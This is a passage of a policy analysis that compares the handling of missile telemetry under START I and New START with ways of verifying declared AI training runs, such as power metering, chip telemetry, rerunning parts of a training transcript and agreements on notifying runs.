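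The independent recording was of limited use without the key, which explained the telemetry's frames and units. American stations had recorded Soviet telemetry for decades before START I, but their analysts had to work these out themselves. A false key would have been risky for the missile's owner, because it had to turn both the tape and the intercepted signal into a plausible flight. The acceleration would have to agree with the speed radar had measured and with when and where the missile came down.

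If a country could choose which flights to share, the receiver could misjudge its missiles even with both a recording and a key. An accurate recording of an old missile doesn't show how a new one performs. START I avoided this problem by covering every test, so a launch notice or a radar track was enough to show that the country had to hand over a tape.

These safeguards could not force a country to measure anything in particular. If it made no relevant measurements during a test, START I required it to provide an acceleration profile based on its engineers' estimates, but according to the American analysis of the protocol, this was unlikely to happen. A government had little reason to fly a missile without instruments, because it would have used up the missile and learned almost nothing. Its engineers needed accurate data, and START I made it transmit the same data to the other side.

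## Records of a training run as a counterpart to telemetry

A company that trains a large model measures the run for its own use, as missile engineers measure a test flight. It watches its chips for faults, saves copies of the model in case of a breakdown, and keeps the code and data. It could give any of these records to a regulator or another government, during the run or afterwards.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, separates two claims that a verifier might want to check. The first is that a declared run was as the company described it, and the second is that no undeclared run took place. A record can be good evidence for the first claim and almost none for the second, just as a genuine tape of one missile flight doesn't show whether there was another.

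### Power meters and chip counters

A power meter that the company does not control is the closest counterpart to a station that listens for telemetry. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then draw less power while they exchange results, so the whole site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference, which means running a finished model, has no such steady rhythm.

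*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a meter on a site's main supply can pick out this rhythm even as it drifts. From five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. With a full day of readings, it still detected at least 87% of runs that used the most effective of eight disguises. In small experiments, that disguise roughly doubled to quadrupled the compute needed to reach the same result. However, all the power readings were simulated. The method also detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would trigger it.

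A sensor closer to the chip can pick up more. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second and distinguished training from inference and from other computing with 97% accuracy. Inspectors are unlikely to get that kind of access to 100,000 chips.

Chips also report their own power draw, temperature, memory use and similar readings. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine such readings once a second from nine Nvidia chip models. Their software recognised training with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads, including disguised ones. The software also mistook 3.06% of other work for training. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips and no training would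 produce about 3,000 false flags, so a verifier would have to look for flags on many connected chips at once.

These readings cost nothing to collect, but they come from the owner's equipment, just as a missile owner's telemetry tapes did. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the owner cannot alter the readings, but acknowledge that software alone cannot guarantee this.

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider holds another set of records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) concludes that the information providers already have can probably show whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute it uses. The provider mostly cannot check the customer's code or data without looking at confidential material. Using these records requires no new technology, but they don't help when the developer owns the data centre.

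### Network traffic

A network tap copies the data that passes along a cable. Taps between the servers could capture parts of the computation, but each would have to handle about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Baker and colleagues therefore propose keeping random samples. Showing from the samples that the site ran only the declared code is harder, and they call it an unsolved problem.

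*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing the tap on the links between the data centre and the outside world, where there is much less traffic. A tap there cannot directly prevent a secret run, but it could make the resulting model harder to get out. At two bytes per parameter, the model from the example run would take up two terabytes. An ordinary 100-gigabit link could carry that in under three minutes, so the tap must record continuously and the verifier must be able to distinguish a model from customers' traffic. Someone could also bypass the tap by carrying the model out on a drive.

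### How a verifier checks a transcript

The fullest record is a training transcript, which contains the code, the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and copies of the parameters saved along the way. A verifier could check the transcript of the example run in four steps:

1. Before the run, the company sends a cryptographic hash of the code, settings and data order.
2. During the run, it saves copies of the model at regular intervals and sends a hash of each.
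3. After the run, the verifier picks some of the intervals at random.
4. The company supplies the saved copies and the data for those intervals. The verifier starts from the earlier copy, repeats the training, and compares the result with the later copy.

The hashes stop the company from changing the record once it knows which intervals the verifier has picked.

This procedure grew out of proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to settle who had trained a model. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit adapted it to arms-control-style checks on AI. He noted that researchers had already forged records that passed the original test. A state that broke an agreement would also be harder to catch than someone who had stolen a model, because it would know the true history of the run and might spend more compute on a forgery than on the run itself.

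Later in 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud published further tests, which Baker and colleagues describe. Someone could cheat by joining the records of two different runs. Only the join would fail a rerun, so rerunning a random sample of intervals would probably miss it, but a test that needs little compute could check every interval for an abrupt jump in the parameters. Another test uses the fact that models retain their most recent training data best. If a saved copy of the model does no better on the data listed just before it than on other data, the list is probably false. The verifier can also require random starting parameters and a random data order, which makes it much harder to construct data that leads to a chosen result.

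These safeguards work better for pretraining than for reinforcement learning, where the model produces data during training and the company can't commit to the order of that data in advance.

Even an accurate transcript of the example run would take a lot of storage, and checking it would take a lot of computation. Each saved copy has to include the running averages that common training methods keep for every parameter. At 12 bytes per parameter, one copy takes 12 terabytes, and hourly copies over 145 days take about 42 petabytes. As with the chips in a register, checking 59 of the intervals between copies would give a 95% chance of finding a false one if 5% were false. But each interval contains an hour's work by 100,000 chips, so a checking site with 1,000 equally efficient chips would need 5,900 hours, or about 246 days. Saving a copy every six minutes would cut this to about 25 days but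 require ten times the storage.

### Why an honest rerun may not match

Two honest runs with the same code, data and starting point can still end with slightly different parameters. Chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits and adds 0.004 to 1.00 twice. The result rounds back to 1.00 each time. If the chip first adds the two small numbers to get 0.008 and then adds 1.00, it gets 1.01. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip and how the work is divided.

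*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that the error in the recomputed parameters grew with the length of the stretch of training being rerun, though it stayed small in the training tests. *SciCheck* (2026) therefore reruns only a few steps at a time from a committed starting point and accepts a result within a set tolerance.

A tolerance has to be wide enough to allow honest differences but too narrow to allow useful cheating. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) set the tolerance in *OVIG* by running the same honest training on ten types of chip, measuring how far the results differed, and drawing a boundary around those differences. They compared gradients, the corrections that training calculates for the parameters, because small deviations show up more clearly in gradients than in the parameters.

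The strict version of the boundary wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps. A looser version, set on one dataset and applied to another, rejected up to 1.1%. The looser version also caught every kind of cheating that Su and colleagues tried, including skipped data and lower-precision arithmetic. In their tests of a check based on the 2023 memory test by itself, an attacker could still change 86% of the targeted predictions. Their whole system added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the initial work of setting the boundary.

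These results come from further training of existing models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. The example model has 250 times as many and would start from nothing. False alarms also add up. If each of 59 checks had a 0.433% chance of failing an honest company, the chance of at least one failure would be

1 − (1 − 0.00433)^59 ≈ 23%.

A single failed check should therefore lead to another check, not to an accusation.

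The alternative is to remove the differences. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the company Gensyn trained with every addition in a fixed order. An auditor can repeat any training step on a different kind of chip, even one in an ordinary computer, and get the same bits. Exact results also make records smaller, because the auditor can compare short hashes. If the audit allows small differences, the company has to keep full copies, since even the slightest difference produces a completely different hash.

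On six servers, Gensyn's method processed data about 5.2 times more slowly than ordinary optimised software, not counting the hashing. With a hash at every step, it was about 6.7 times slower, although Gensyn expects to remove most of the time that hashing adds. At 5.2 times slower, the example run would take just over two years instead of 145 days. Nobody knows whether the same slowdown would apply at that scale, because Open-1B used about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the example run.

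Inference is easier to reproduce than training. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a verifier can reproduce a model's outputs exactly, without slowing the original work, if the operator records the hardware, software, batch sizes and a few other details. This could help with reinforcement learning, because the model uses inference to produce its attempts.

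### Checking the example run

Suppose the verifier has counted 100,000 chips at the site and a meter confirms that they were busy for the full 145 days. Dividing the declared total by the chips' peak output over that time gives the planned utilisation of 0.4. That is plausible, since the ordinary software that Donaghy and colleagues used for comparison reached 0.266 to 0.405, depending on the number of servers. But 0.5 would also be plausible, and at that level the company could finish the declared run on 80,000 chips in the same 145 days. The other 20,000 could train a second model with 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP.

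| True utilisation | What the chips could compute in 145 days | Room for an undeclared run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP | None |
| 0.408 | 5.1 × 10^26 | 10^25, the European threshold |
| 0.44 | 5.5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 0.48 | 6.0 × 10^26 | 10^26, the threshold in Biden's revoked order |
| 0.50 | 6.25 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^26 |

The company would have to understate its utilisation by only 2% to hide a run at the European threshold. Baker and colleagues mention that Meta's training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day, so ordinary variation is nearly as large as the understatement the verifier would have to detect.

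The verifier could assume a high utilisation and ask the company to explain any chip time the declared run does not account for. If the verifier assumed 0.5 and an honest company achieved only 0.4, the run would account for 80% of the chips' time and the company could not explain the other 20%. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best level achievable in practice and helping companies reach it. Rerunning the company's code on a small site would give only an unreliable estimate of that level. In Gensyn's comparison, utilisation with ordinary software fell from 40.5% on one server to 26.6% on six, largely because of slow connections between them.

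Metered energy gives a second check. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which H100 servers drew at most 8.4 kilowatts during AI training, 18% below the 10.2 kilowatts the manufacturer gives. Such a server usually holds eight chips, so the example run would need 12,500 of them. At the measured peak, they would use

12,500 × 8.4 kW × 3,472 hours ≈ 365 gigawatt-hours,

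not counting cooling. At the manufacturer's figure, the total would be about 443 gigawatt-hours. A verifier who expected the higher total would not notice an extra 21,000 chips running throughout, which could train a model with about 10^26 FLOP. Measuring a few of the site's own servers first would close most of that gap.

Even a perfect energy reading would probably not reveal that the company had split its chips 80,000 to 20,000, because all 100,000 would be busy for the same 145 days either way. Higher utilisation tends to raise power use, but the two are only loosely related. Gensyn's chips averaged about half their full power at only about 5% utilisation.

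### Looking for undeclared runs

Rerunning parts of the declared transcript would not expose the second run either, because every interval of the declared run could be genuine and the second run absent from the record. Shavit suggested that companies publish hashed transcripts voluntarily, but recognised that this would not prove they had trained nothing else.

His full scheme is meant to solve the problem with records from the chips. At random times, software built into each chip would copy the part of the model held in its memory and store a hash of the copy. An inspector who later picked that chip could ask for a transcript that accounted for the hash. If the chip had been used in a hidden run, the company could not provide an honest transcript without revealing the run.

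A chip would need to save its memory only about once every ten days. In the example run, 100,000 chips would produce about 1.45 million such records, but inspectors would look at few of them. Shavit calculates that if a company with 100,000 H100s trained a model to twice a limit of about 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching it within a month of the end of training if they examined about 770 chips a year. For a limit of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, 60 chips a year would be enough.

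The calculation assumes that the owner cannot turn off the logging or forge its results, and that inspectors know about all the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examines a related design, a separate processor in a tamper-proof case that would record what an AI chip does. It concludes that the design needs more research before it could withstand a determined opponent.

A simpler way is to make some chips unsuitable for large runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes dividing them into small groups with slow outside connections, so that the groups could not exchange training updates fast enough to work on one model. The verifier would inspect the cables and would not have to interpret logs. The company would lose flexibility at those sites and could not use their chips for the 100,000-chip example run.

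### Keeping the records secret

A training transcript reveals nearly everything about how a company builds its models, while a power reading reveals little. The transcript includes saved copies of the model itself, and a competitor could learn from the code and data how to make another. Open-1B had no such secrets to protect because Gensyn published the saved copies, code and data. The method proposed by Su and colleagues does not protect the data if a dispute leads to a rerun.

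Shavit's answer is a small data centre that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside. The company would first send only hashes. It would later bring the transcript to the site, where the chips would check it against the hashes, rerun the chosen intervals of training and report whether they passed. Baker and colleagues also rely on such sites, but list building them as an unsolved problem. An American company might worry that Chinese inspectors would smuggle out its model, while China might suspect that American-made chips would give false results.

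Reporting only results limits disclosure much as START I's unnamed measurements did. The verifier might learn that the run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and passed 59 checks, without seeing any of the data. The two sides would still have to agree on which questions the verifier may ask, because a verifier who could ask thousands of yes-or-no questions about the training data could reconstruct much of it.

Shavit also wants verifiers to keep some of their tests secret, so that a company has to commit to its record without knowing which tests a forgery would have to pass. This secrecy conflicts with the company's interest in inspecting every program that touches its data. The United States faced a similar choice when it refused to tell the Soviet Union which telemetry American monitors were missing.

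Delay could make disclosure easier to accept. A company might refuse to disclose its code during training but agree a year later, when competitors had caught up. In the meantime, the hashes would prevent it from altering the record undetected. Baker and colleagues suggest storing programs securely for later analysis because better tests may exist by then, and the prospect of those tests could deter cheating now. But with delayed disclosure, the verifier would learn of a false declaration only after the model was in use, and the company might claim to have lost the files. An agreement could treat a missing transcript as a breach, as START I did with a missing tape.

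### Whether the conditions for trusting telemetry are met

Missile telemetry was most credible when the receiver had its own recording, had the key to read it, and knew that the owner had not chosen which tests to share. Training records only partly meet these conditions.

| Condition | Counterpart for a training run | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver's own recording | Meters and taps outside the company's control, or a cloud provider's records | Partly met for rented chips; the site-level power method has been tried only on simulated data |
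| A key to the recording | Code, settings and data order, tested by rerunning intervals | Met for small models; unproven at the scale of the example run |
| No choice of which tests to share | Logs from every chip, or a full account of all chip time | Not met |

Recording a training run independently also takes more cooperation than recording a missile test did. Either side could listen to the other's telemetry without permission, but a power meter or network tap has to be installed inside or next to the company's data centre, and the company or its government can refuse to allow it.

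The key is the most advanced of the three, because reruns can test whether the code and data produce the saved copies. A government could request this test today for a small model if the developer agreed to open its files. For a run like the example, the government would have to choose between a tolerance that nobody has tested at that scale and exact methods that could make training several times slower.

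The last condition matters most to a government that fears a hidden run. Under START I, radar and launch notices showed how many telemetry tapes each side had to hand over. No comparable count of training runs exists, so a company could provide a flawless transcript of the 80,000-chip run without disclosing the 20,000-chip run.

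## How the New START exchanges stopped

New START's exchanges ended well before the treaty did. Inspections stopped in March 2020, and by June 2023 the two governments had also stopped sending each other data, notices of missile movements and telemetry. The limits on weapons stayed in force until 5 February 2026.

### From a joint pause to a refusal

The United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, but they kept exchanging data and notifications. In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause, and on 8 August it told Russia it intended to send inspectors. Russia responded by exempting all its sites from inspection. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a summary in the American Journal of International Law, dates this response to 9 August but cites a Russian statement of 8 August.

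Russia said that American travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States, and that only the Americans would therefore have been able to inspect. The United States replied that it was ready to admit them, but according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), Russia had not announced an inspection since 25 February 2020.

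The treaty let a host temporarily exempt sites from inspection. The State Department argued that this clause covered specific conditions at specific sites, and that Russia had named none. The American reading is more convincing, because a government that could exempt every site without giving a local reason would never have to accept an inspection.

The two sides could have discussed this in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint body, which was due to meet in Egypt that November. Russia called off the meeting four days beforehand, blaming Washington for the state of relations. The treaty allowed a delay of up to 45 days, as Lawfare explains, but Russia refused to set a new date.

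On 31 January 2023 the State Department accused Russia of breaking the treaty by refusing inspections and failing to hold the meeting. It was the first such accusation by the United States, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). Russia's Foreign Ministry rejected the finding on 8 February. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, the ministry called any concession "unjustified, untimely, and inappropriate" until Washington dropped its hostile policy, but reaffirmed its "unwavering commitment" to New START in the same statement.

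### The suspension and the legal argument

Thirteen days later, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation but not withdrawing. Russia formally notified the United States on 28 February and stopped sending the treaty's data and notices the same day. It promised to keep to the limits and to go on announcing missile launches.

Russia gave two legal grounds. The first was a material breach. Russia accused the United States of exceeding the treaty's limits (the dispute over converted launch tubes and bombers) and of obstructing Russian inspections. The second was a fundamental change of circumstances. The Foreign Ministry said that the United States was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" in the war in Ukraine, and that this contradicted the principles in the treaty's preamble.

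International law recognises both grounds, but Russia's case for each was weak. Russia had complained about the conversions since 2018 but kept exchanging data for five years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Congress provided $62 million in 2025 for work to reopen the converted tubes. This supports Russia's suspicion that the United States could reverse the conversions, though the treaty did not require them to be permanent. Under the usual legal test, changed circumstances count only if they radically transform the duties that remain. The war made Russia less willing to report its missiles but did not change what reporting involved.

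The State Department called the suspension legally invalid in a note of 14 March, so in its view Russia still owed every inspection and notice. No court could rule on the dispute. The two governments could have taken it to the commission, but Russia refused an American request for an emergency session that month.

### What the United States withheld in return

The United States took countermeasures rather than suspending the treaty. Under international law, countermeasures let a state withhold something it owes to bring the other side back into compliance, but they must be proportionate and reversible. The State Department told Russia about the US measures beforehand.

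The United States withheld its six-monthly data on 30 March 2023, after confirming that Russia would not send its own. In May it published its totals, which were only a small part of the withheld data: 662 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,419 warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers in all.

The United States kept sending notices of changes until 1 June, although it had received none from Russia since 28 February. The two countries together had averaged roughly six notices a day since 2011. If the United States accounted for half of that rate, it sent Russia about 270 notices in those three months. From 1 June it withheld notices and telemetry, and revoked Russian inspectors' visas and the standing flight clearances for their aircraft.

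| Exchange | When Russia stopped | When the United States stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | August 2022, after the joint pause of March 2020 | 1 June 2023 |
| Commission meetings | November 2022 | Remained willing to meet |
| Notices of changes | 28 February 2023 | 1 June 2023 |
| Six-monthly data | 30 March 2023 (first update missed) | 30 March 2023, in response |
| Telemetry | February 2023 | 1 June 2023 |
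| Launch notices under the 1988 agreement | Continues | Continues |
| Exercise notices under the 1989 agreement | Still in force | Still in force |

Once Russia stopped attending the commission, the two sides could no longer agree on how many telemetry recordings to share, so neither owed one.

### What Washington still knew about Russian warheads

Russia's last declared warhead total, one below the treaty limit, was dated 1 September 2022. Under the treaty's exchange schedule, the newest figure should never have been more than about seven months old, but this one was 41 months old when the treaty expired.

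The State Department had already warned in January 2023 that the lack of inspections threatened its ability to check the warhead limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. The Federation of American Scientists writes that State Department reports after the suspension found no large-scale activity above the limits. The department called the possible small excess in 2024 a serious compliance concern but did not consider Russia's violations a threat to American national security. The department does not appear to have published a report for 2025.

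The *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* for 2024 explains how the missing notices had helped analysts count warheads. If a Russian submarine with 16 missiles, each carrying four warheads, goes into a long overhaul and the crew removes the missiles, the number of deployed warheads falls by 64. Satellite photographs may show the submarine in dock, but they cannot show how many warheads each missile carried. The notices would have reported the missiles' change of status, and the latest data would have given the warhead total for the submarine's base.

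In December 2024 Russia repeated that it would keep to the limits, but it declined to discuss the American concern or provide information that might have eased it.

Outside estimates could not show whether Russia had exceeded the treaty's warhead limit. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites a 2025 estimate by the Federation of American Scientists of about 1,718 deployed Russian warheads. That figure is above the limit but can't be compared with it directly, because the federation includes the weapons it believes are at bomber bases, whereas New START counted one warhead for each deployed bomber.

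### Expiry and the state of talks

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for one more year if the United States did the same. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally replied. American officials objected that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. On the day it ended, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

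Russian and US officials reportedly discussed an informal six-month extension in Abu Dhabi. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said an extension could only be formal, according to WSOC-TV's *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start*. On 11 February, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would observe the limits for as long as the United States did. Six days later, Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, denied that the two countries had such an understanding, according to RFE/RL's *New START*, and said the limits no longer bound the United States.

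Talks on a replacement had not begun by late 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed that the five long-established nuclear powers (itself, Russia, China, Britain and France) notify each other of launches, but had not won agreement. On 19 November, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that they set no deadline or format for it, and that they also pledged closer cooperation on artificial intelligence. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks, either with the United States alone or with China included, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

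### Why the reports stopped before the limits did

Each government sent information largely to get the other's. When Russia stopped, the United States had little else to withhold. It could have deployed more warheads instead, but the Federation of American Scientists estimated that loading more onto submarines would take many months, and removing them would also take time. But it could stop or restart notices with a single order. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the aim was to keep Russia from benefiting from a treaty it refused to follow.

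Russia did not return to the exchanges. A State Department official said on 2 June 2023 that Moscow had refused to change course, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. Withholding information puts pressure on the other side only if that side needs it. Russia probably lost less from the American response than the United States had lost from the suspension, because American officials publish a good deal about their nuclear forces in budgets and congressional testimony.

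The limits lasted longer because keeping them suited both governments. Russia last declared 540 deployed missiles and bombers, well below the limit of 700, and both countries had planned their new weapons around the treaty. If Russia had openly exceeded the warhead limit, the United States could have answered by loading its own spare warheads. Russia gave up little by stopping its reports and promising to keep the limits, but the promise became harder to check each year.

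### Whether separate notices last longer

The break of February 2023 is the best available test of whether a separate, undemanding notice is more likely to survive a dispute. The two governments stopped one kind of notice and kept another during the same dispute, and both kinds went through the same pair of centers. Neither bad relations nor the channel can therefore explain the difference.

But the launch notices came under a separate agreement and also revealed much less than New START's notices about individual missiles. Russia may have cared more about keeping details of individual missiles secret than about which treaty required it to share them.

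Russia suspended New START but still promised to keep the treaty's limits. A government can evidently choose to keep following parts of a suspended treaty, even without a separate agreement covering them. But a separate agreement clearly mattered when New START expired, because a launch notice required only by that treaty would have lost its legal basis.

The few other cases are mixed. India and Pakistan kept their launch agreement through a crisis in spring 2025, but they accuse each other of failing to give notices. Russia stopped its notices under the Hague Code in 2008, even though the code was separate from any cap and required little. The record is therefore better evidence that separating notices from a cap protects them when the cap ends than that it protects them during a quarrel.

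### A notice of training runs with or without a cap

Two governments could put brief notifications of training runs in a separate agreement, with no end date and 12 months' warning required before either leaves. If they later signed a treaty setting a limit, it could require fuller data, such as lists of chips and records of runs. The brief notifications would then continue if that treaty ended.

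If the lists and records stopped, a receiver would have almost nothing to check the short notice against, whereas each side could still detect the other's missile launches after 2023. The last list of data centres would also go out of date quickly. If a country's stock of AI chips doubled every year, a list 41 months old would show less than a tenth of its chips.

A single treaty that both capped training runs and required notice of them would give both sides more reason to care about each notice, because a false one could hide a run above the cap. It would also give a company near the cap a reason to lie. And one side could end the notices by suspending the treaty over an unrelated dispute, as Russia suspended New START over Ukraine.

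Domestic law could limit the damage if governments stopped exchanging notices. Companies would still have to report training runs to their own governments, which could store the notices and send each other a cryptographic hash of each one. If the exchange resumed, each government could hand over its stored notices and use the hashes to show that it had not rewritten them.

### Responding to a late, false or missing notice

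The American countermeasures are a partial model for notices of training runs. The United States first withheld the six-monthly data and added other measures two months later, but it never stopped sending launch notices. Governments could similarly keep sending each training run's start date and country throughout a dispute, and withhold only the planned compute and other details.

The table applies this to the example run, with steps that the two sides would agree on in advance.

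| What the receiver finds | First step | If the sender does not put it right |
|---|---|---|
| The notice arrives three days after the start | Ask for an explanation within ten days | Require a longer notice period for the sender's next runs |
| The notice gives 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but the run used 8 × 10^26 | Ask for a corrected notice and the reason for the increase | Ask to rerun randomly chosen parts of the training |
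| The sender gave no notice of the run | Ask for the notice, the records and an investigation of the company | Withhold details of the receiver's own runs, then apply penalties agreed in advance |

Withholding details would have little effect on a country that trains no large models or can learn about the other side's runs from the press. Restrictions on chip sales would hurt more, but they would bring trade policy into the dispute and might be slow to reverse. They would suit a repeated or deliberate breach better than a first missed notice.

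The rules should also cover refusals to discuss a problem. Under New START, one government could stop the commission's work by refusing to meet. An agreement on training runs could let the receiver move to the next step if it got no answer within 30 days. Any exemption should name the run, the reason and an end date, so that a government could not exempt every run the way Russia exempted every missile site.

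### Telling an error from a breach

The receiver should first check whether the notice was lost in transit. Numbering notices in sequence, as under New START, would keep a lost notice from being mistaken for a secret run, but it would not reveal a run for which the sender never wrote a notice.

Declared compute figures need a margin of error. If the two sides adopted the European Commission's 30%, the company in the example would not have to explain a total of 6 × 10^26 FLOP, but it would have to explain 8 × 10^26. It may have extended the run from 145 days to 232 because the model was still improving, as honest developers do. It would have decided this before day 145, and if it sent a new notice then, the change was probably innocent. If it said nothing until the receiver asked, it would have to explain why, and dated orders for chip time could show when it had made the decision.

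A pattern is better evidence than any single error. If honest mistakes were equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that six in a row would all understate the compute is

0.5^6 = 1/64, or about 1.6%.

However, even honest forecasts may tend to be too low, because companies extend promising runs. The receiver should compare each company's errors with other companies' and look harder at errors that bring a run just under a threshold.

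Between states, the receiver also has to judge whether the other government knew about the undeclared run. If that government investigates the company, shares its findings and imposes a serious fine, this is some evidence that the company deceived it too. If the government refuses to investigate, the receiver still cannot be sure that the government knew, but has good reason to treat the missing notice as the government's own breach.
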